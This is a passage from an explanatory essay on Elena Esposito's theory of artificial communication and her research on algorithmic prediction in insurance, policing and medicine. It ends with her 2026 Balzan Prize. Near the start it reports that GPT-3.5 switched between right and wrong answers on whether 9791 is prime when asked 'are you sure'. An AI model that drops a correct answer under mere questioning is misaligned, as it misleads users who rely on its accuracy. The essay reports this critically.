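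In the first conversation, they wrote that Mandy was taller than Bill and Bill taller than Charles, and then asked about "Mandi". The chatbot treated this as a misspelling and answered that Mandy was the tallest. When they did the same with Zara and "Sara", it answered that it had no information about Sara. Either reply is defensible, but the chatbot never asked whether they had misspelled the name or meant someone else, as a person might have.

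In the second, they wrote that they had dropped a violin on a bottle and it broke. The chatbot assumed that the violin had broken, so they tried several corrections. When they said they had meant the bottle, not the violin, it apologised and described the accident correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left small pieces of glass, it apologised again but described someone dropping a bottle.

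The third conversation was about whether 9791 is prime, which it is. The chatbot said it was not, arguing that 97 × 101 = 9797, which is true but concerns a different number. When they asked whether it was sure, it switched to the correct answer, and when they asked again, it switched back. After further questions it settled on the correct answer. On some other topics, they could not get it to give a wrong answer this way.

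Pütz and Esposito conclude that a chatbot can take part in repair without understanding what the trouble was, because the user supplies the words it needs. They point out that before each reply, the model receives the entire conversation as one text and continues it, without keeping a separate record of how it interpreted the user's words. They think users need to learn how to communicate with such machines, and that this matters more than improving the machines' computational skills.

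Three conversations that the researchers wrote themselves can only illustrate an argument, not test it. Pütz and Esposito don't report how often the failures occur, and they don't compare the chatbot with other models or with people, who also sometimes answer without asking what someone meant. They call the successful violin repair accidental because a vaguer correction failed, but one could equally conclude that the model understood the clear correction and not the vague one. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and several generations of models have followed it, so its trouble with 9791 is poor evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

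In a later study of Italian and German conversations with chatbots, Thaler (2025), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, distinguishes users who try to repair a misunderstanding from those who pass over it. This is relevant to Pütz and Esposito's advice because a user who passes over a misunderstanding gives the chatbot no information about it.

### Does it matter whether the machine understands?

The obvious objection to Esposito's theory is that algorithms can seem intelligent. The philosopher D'Ambrosio raises it in his approving review, *Intelligent or Communicative?* (2023). He and his co-author gave GPT-3 their latest book and asked for a review. The result read as if someone well informed and fairly skilled had written it, and he thought it would be difficult to argue that its author was not intelligent. Esposito persuades him otherwise. For example, he agrees with her that the Turing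 test, in which a machine passes if people take it for a human, tests communication rather than intelligence. But he ends by comparing AI to most other tools, which are good or bad depending on who uses them. This doesn't fit her theory particularly well, since people don't communicate with most tools.

Noema's *GPT’s Very Inhuman Mind* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar experience. The writer asks ChatGPT whether a wooden computer would work, and it answers that wood does not conduct electricity. When the writer suggests a conductive hardwood, ChatGPT replies that the conductivity would still be far too low. The essay treats these answers as fluent reasoning about things that do not exist.

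Esposito could reply that her theory leads one to expect fluent answers, but she could say this about any answer. According to Luhmann, nobody has access to anyone else's thoughts, so a speaker can judge whether a listener understood only by what the listener does next. Pütz and Esposito cite conversation analysts who take much the same view, that people carry on as long as they see no evidence of a misunderstanding. But Pütz and Esposito judge the chatbot partly by how it computes its replies. There may be good reasons for that, but it means they hold machines to a different standard from people.

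The comparison with flight also helps her argument less than it seems to. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so if the comparison holds, it suggests that machines may be intelligent in a different way from people, not that they lack intelligence.

Esposito's account of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gives a good example of people learning from an algorithm but misdescribes how the program worked. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo astonished observers with its 37th move in one game. Lee later won a game with an equally unlikely move, and Esposito writes that he had learned from the machine. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through likely moves by both players and estimating who would win, but Esposito wrote that it made no predictions and did not imagine its opponent's perspective.

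She added that no algorithm can generate possibilities that are not implicit in the data people supply. Two months after her article came out, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had been given the rules but no human games to rework. It learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Mathematics is a harder test of Esposito's limit on what algorithms can do. In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. It implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models had learned from texts by human mathematicians,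 but human mathematicians learn from such texts too. The proof was implicit in the axioms only in the sense that every theorem is, and if Esposito's limit allows algorithms to find whatever is implicit in that sense, it no longer excludes anything.

*Law and algorithmic rationality* (2026), a legal reading of her book, attributes to her the view that algorithms produce neither meaning nor knowledge. The claim about knowledge is hard to maintain if a model can prove a theorem nobody had proved before. Esposito was more careful in 2017, when she wrote that people can learn from machines things that no one knew before.

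If "without understanding" means "without consciousness", the proof does not settle whether the phrase still describes such systems, and it is hard to see what machine output could. But we ordinarily say that a student understands a theorem if she can use it on a problem she has never seen, and in that sense the phrase no longer fits. This undermines Esposito's claim that algorithms succeed because they do not understand. At most, the claim was true of some algorithms, such as early web search.

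Either way, her more basic claim still stands: an algorithm can be a partner in communication whether or not it understands. A mathematician who learns something about waves from the proof has drawn information from it, and that is enough for communication on Luhmann's definition, whatever happened inside the model. With the Lean version, a computer can confirm that every step is valid before anyone has understood the proof, though mathematicians who want to know why the conjecture is true still have to read it.

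## What has she found about algorithmic prediction, and what does she say about AI now?

The European Research Council (ERC) grant that took Esposito back to Bologna, awarded in 2019 under the council's 2018 call, paid for a project called "The Future of Prediction". The University of Bologna's *The Future of Prediction* lists the funding as 2,084,429 euros and the dates as February 2020 to January 2026.

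A traditional statistical forecast is about a group. An actuary may know that roughly ten in a thousand drivers will have a serious accident next year, but neither the actuary nor the drivers know which ten. Companies that use machine learning promise a score for one particular person. In the project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Esposito calls shared uncertainty about the future a resource, and asks what happens to the institutions that depend on it when it disappears. She chose to study insurance, medicine and policing. In insurance, individual forecasts could make people less willing to share risks.

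### Insurance and shared uncertainty

Alberto Cevolini, a sociologist at Modena and Reggio Emilia, worked with Esposito on insurance throughout the project. In their 2020 paper *From pool to profile*, they argue that people join an insurance pool because none of them knows who will have the accident. Those who have no accident pay for those who do, and everyone is protected in the meantime.

A made-up example shows how much insurance depends on not knowing who will have an accident. Suppose that ten of 1,000 drivers will each cause 20,000 euros of damage next year. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, a premium of 200 euros per driver covers it all. If someone could name the ten in advance, the other 990 would have no reason to pay, and the ten would each face a premium of 20,000 euros, equal to the damage itself, so insurance would not protect them. If the forecast were only somewhat better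 than before, it might separate 500 careful drivers, one of whom will have an accident, from 500 careless ones, nine of whom will. The careful drivers would then pay 40 euros each and the careless ones 360.

The more modest forecast is more realistic and makes the threat look smaller. A careless driver still has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year without an accident, and she still can't know whether she will. In Esposito's terms, the driver's score belongs to the present future and the accident to a future present. The driver therefore still has a reason to insure herself, and the insurer can still pool her risk with others, but she loses the careful drivers' contribution to her premium. In *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, Cevolini and Esposito (2025) distinguish pools in which all members pay according to their own risk from pools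 in which low-risk members subsidise the rest. Individual forecasts threaten the subsidies, but they don't abolish the pool unless they are perfect.

The 2020 article is more original about how the relationship between insurer and customer might change. A no-claims bonus depends on whether the customer has reported an accident, which is easy to check. If the reward depends on data from a black box in the car, the insurer has to decide what counts as safe driving, and a customer who has never had an accident may disagree. Cevolini and Esposito imagine a mother who drives out at night to fetch her son from a nightclub, because drunk drivers make those roads dangerous. Her score falls even though she is being careful. A baker who drives to work at night would miss the discount if he refused the box, but if he installed it, his night driving would count against him.

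François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance, called insurance a "liberator of action", because people attempt more when others will share the loss. Cevolini and Esposito's larger concern is that behavioural pricing will make insurance discourage people from acting instead. They point out that the American insurer Progressive advised customers of its Snapshot policy to "drive less overall". Motor insurance is a weak example, since some of the driving that such pricing discourages would have injured other people. The concern is more persuasive for new businesses and unconventional ways of life, which they also mention.

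Most of this has not happened. In 2020 Cevolini and Esposito already warned that insurers were not using predictive algorithms to set prices. Their 2025 article draws on eight interviews from 2020–21 and twelve from 2023–24. They report that insurers still calculate premiums mainly from traditional statistics and use behavioural scores only to determine rewards such as vouchers and cashback. One software provider told them that insurers prefer to be "all carrot and no stick". According to Cevolini and Esposito, the companies quickly realised that exact individual premiums would undermine the pool, and many now coach their customers to try to prevent accidents and illness.

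This raises a different worry that customers who follow the advice will no longer want to share costs with those who eat fast food and never exercise, even if poverty or poor schooling leaves some people little choice. The worry is reasonable, but only policyholders could confirm it, and the twelve recent interviews were with professionals in the field instead.

### Does feedback improve driving?

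*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) examines whether customers respond to coaching, using data from a motor insurer in western Europe. Esposito is one of the six authors, and three of the others work for Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. The data cover 498 customers who joined over nine months from March 2022. A phone app scored every trip from 0 to 100 on phone use, speeding, risky manoeuvres and circumstances such as night driving, and marked the driver's mistakes on a map. The insurer paid no rewards, so the researchers could study the effect of feedback alone.

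They first compared each driver's later weeks with his or her first week, and ignored differences of five points or less. Scores were higher in 35.5 percent of the 3,921 later weeks and lower in 42 percent. They then fitted a straight line to the scores of each of the 212 drivers who had at least eight weeks of data. On this measure 30 drivers improved, 42 got worse, 12 stayed about the same and 128 showed no significant trend. (The article gives the share of improvers as 15.15 percent, but 30 out of 212 is 14.2 percent.)

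Even 30 may be too high, because the researchers counted a trend as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to 20 percent of the time, where the usual limit is 5 percent. If nobody's driving had changed, about 42 of the 212 drivers would still have shown a significant trend, and about 21 of those would have appeared to improve.

The results look better for the weakest drivers. The researchers divided the customers into four groups by their first-week score. In the lowest group, about 60 percent of later weeks were better than the first, compared with about 6 percent in the highest group. They say this is because bad drivers have more room for improvement. But the same pattern would appear even if the app had no effect, because drivers whose first week was unusually bad or unusually good will probably have a more typical one next. To tell the two explanations apart,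 the researchers would have needed a comparison group that received no feedback.

Cevolini and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether customers looked at the app, and most barely did. In the median week a customer spent 12 seconds on it. The weaker drivers tended to drive better in weeks when they spent more time on the app, but the connection was less clear over the whole period. The best drivers used the app most, whether or not they improved, so careful people may simply also be the ones who read their feedback. The researchers concede that the connection is weak and suspect that customers showed little interest because they got no rewards. They cite an American study in which drivers with a financial incentive raised their average score from 62 to 68 within 26 weeks, though bad drivers dropping out may have contributed to the rise.

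The end of the article most resembles Esposito's earlier books. Insurers could also record how people use the app and reward them for it, but then customers might learn to change how they use the app instead of how they drive. For example, a father who is late for the school run might turn his phone off, then switch it on again for the calm drive to work. Like the traders in her book on finance, he acts on what he expects someone else to observe.

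### Police forecasts

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an interim report on the project, notes that predicting crime does not by itself prevent it. If police officers learn that burglaries are likely in a district, they still have to decide what to do. If they send a patrol and no burglaries happen, they can't easily tell whether they prevented one or the forecast was wrong.

Some scholars fear that computers make the police "abstract", or remote from the communities they work in. In 2024 Esposito and Simon Egbert, a sociologist on her team, published a study of a geographical analysis unit in a German state criminal police office. According to the summary on Bielefeld University's project page, they found that officers could combine anonymous data with local knowledge, which led to more focused cooperation with local organisations. They call the result "precision policing". Because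 the study covers only one unit, it can show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

Egbert and his colleague Maximilian Heimstädt followed up in 2025 with an account of twelve months among the designers of a German crime prediction system. The designers adjusted the number of predictions, and the times and areas they covered, to what they thought patrol officers could act on. The predictions officers receive therefore reflect the designers' judgement about officers as well as a forecast about crime. Neither finding shows whether such forecasts are fair, although Esposito's proposal had named bias as the central problem in this field.

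### Precision medicine

In 2023, Esposito, Dominik Hofmann and Costanza Coloni asked whether a predicted future can still be open. They examined precision medicine, in which doctors fit treatment to the individual patient, often using genetic data. Doctors call a prediction actionable if they can use it to intervene. For instance, if a test shows that a tumour will probably respond to a certain drug, the patient gains an option.

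The three authors argue that algorithmic forecasting makes use of features that used to be weaknesses of probabilistic forecasts. One is that a forecast can change the future it describes. A doctor who predicts that a patient will get worse without treatment hopes to prevent that outcome, though economists may regard the same effect as a nuisance. An individual forecast can therefore widen a person's choices as well as narrow them. Insurance seems to differ in that the driver gets a score rather than a treatment.

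Researchers still use statistics about large groups, though. Esposito, Angelini and Schneider analysed medical articles from 2000 to 2019 and found that epidemiologists close to clinical work were adopting machine learning faster than those who study whole populations. They suggest that these two branches of epidemiology are separating again.

In 2025, Hofmann and Esposito published a further study, on molecular tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists use molecular data to discuss a patient's treatment. They observed meetings and interviewed participants. Algorithms contributed at every stage of processing the data, but according to Bielefeld University's summary, the participants neither acknowledged nor mentioned this. Hofmann and Esposito argue that the boards make algorithms usable in medicine, and do so more effectively the less anyone notices. Patients might not find this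 reassuring, since specialists are unlikely to question a step that nobody mentions.

### Explanation without transparency

Esposito does not think doctors, judges or customers need to see how a machine works internally. She argued this in a 2021 article on law and in "Explaining Machines", a symposium she edited for *Sociologica* in 2022. Her 2024 German book for general readers, *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* (communication with incomprehensible machines), is about the broader question of how people can control machines they don't understand.

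Esposito starts from how people explain their decisions to each other. They give reasons that make sense to the listener, and rephrase them if necessary, without describing what their neurons were doing. She thinks a machine should likewise give users reformulations they can work with, and need not reveal how it computes its results. This fits her theory that communication depends on what the receiver can draw from a message. It also implies that a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same result.

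In law, Esposito concludes that algorithms may explain too much and too precisely. A judge who writes that a driver failed to take reasonable care leaves later lawyers room to argue about what that means. An exact list of weighted factors would leave them less room, and she fears that this would make decisions harder to contest and the law less independent. She may be right about the legal system as a whole, but a defendant denied bail because of a risk score would probably rather have the list, because he can't dispute a factor he doesn't know about.

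A more serious objection is that an explanation can be useful to the listener but wrong about how the machine works. Suppose an insurance app attributes a driver's low score to harsh braking when the actual cause is her night driving. She understands the explanation and brakes more gently, but her score stays low. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can inspect directly.

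Esposito could answer that people also give false accounts of their reasons, and that we find this out by asking more questions and watching what they do. According to Bielefeld University, she wants users to obtain "relevant and controlled information", and the word "controlled" leaves room for such checks. The driver can test the app's explanation by braking gently for a week, without looking inside the app. Esposito is therefore right that explanation doesn't require transparency. But the explanation does have to describe correctly how the app would respond if the driver changed her behaviour, and the driver's satisfaction with it is no evidence that it does. A cancer patient can't try several treatments to check an explanation, so somebody else has to test the system for her, and may well need to look inside it.

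### Her current view of AI

Esposito applied her theory to large language models in "Answer Engines and Other Communication Partners" (2026). Archives, catalogues and search engines helped people reach more communication partners, who were often distant or anonymous. A chatbot, she argues, is itself a partner, because it answers each user individually. She uses this idea to explain what chatbots can and can't do, including their hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible), and still prefers it to describing them as an advanced form of artificial intelligence. In 2017 she had left open whether people really communicate with algorithms, but the title of the 2026 article strongly suggests she now thinks they do.

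She has also described chatbots as prediction machines. In May 2024 she organised a conference in New York with the sociologist David Stark and Omar Besbes of Columbia Business School. Bielefeld University's announcement, *The Future of Prediction*, attributes ChatGPT's supposed intelligence to its ability to predict the most appropriate or likely continuation of a conversation. Skill at prediction doesn't rule out intelligence, however, and the description is now incomplete at best, because developers also train models by rewarding them for correct solutions to problems.

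Columbia Business School's report on the conference gives her view that algorithmic prediction differs fundamentally from traditional statistics. Her work on insurance makes the distinction look less sharp. In 2020 she and Cevolini associated statistics with causes and algorithms with mere correlations, but the telematics study reverses this. The traditional variables, age and gender, only stand in for risk, while the newly recorded behaviour, such as using a phone at the wheel, causes accidents.

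Her next book may deal with this. She worked on it in 2025–26 as a fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. Introducing an interview with her from June, Gaetani (2026), in *At the Forefront of Prediction Research*, describes it as a book about how statistical models and machine learning work in combination, and about the social consequences. Insurers already combine the two, setting the premium by one method and the reward by the other.

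### The Balzan Prize

The Balzan Foundation announced Esposito's prize in September 2026. The citation praises her concept of artificial communication and her empirical research on prediction in finance, medicine and public policy, which presumably includes the studies of insurance and policing. The Falling Walls Foundation honoured her work on shared uncertainty in 2021, according to Gaetani. The ERC (2026) counts 17 Balzan winners among the researchers it has funded.

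President Sergio Mattarella handed her the prize on 19 November at the Quirinale, the presidential palace in Rome, as Il Giornale del Lazio's *Quirinale, il Presidente Mattarella consegna i Premi Balzan 2026* (2026) reports. The prize is worth 750,000 Swiss francs, half of which she must spend on research projects by young scholars.
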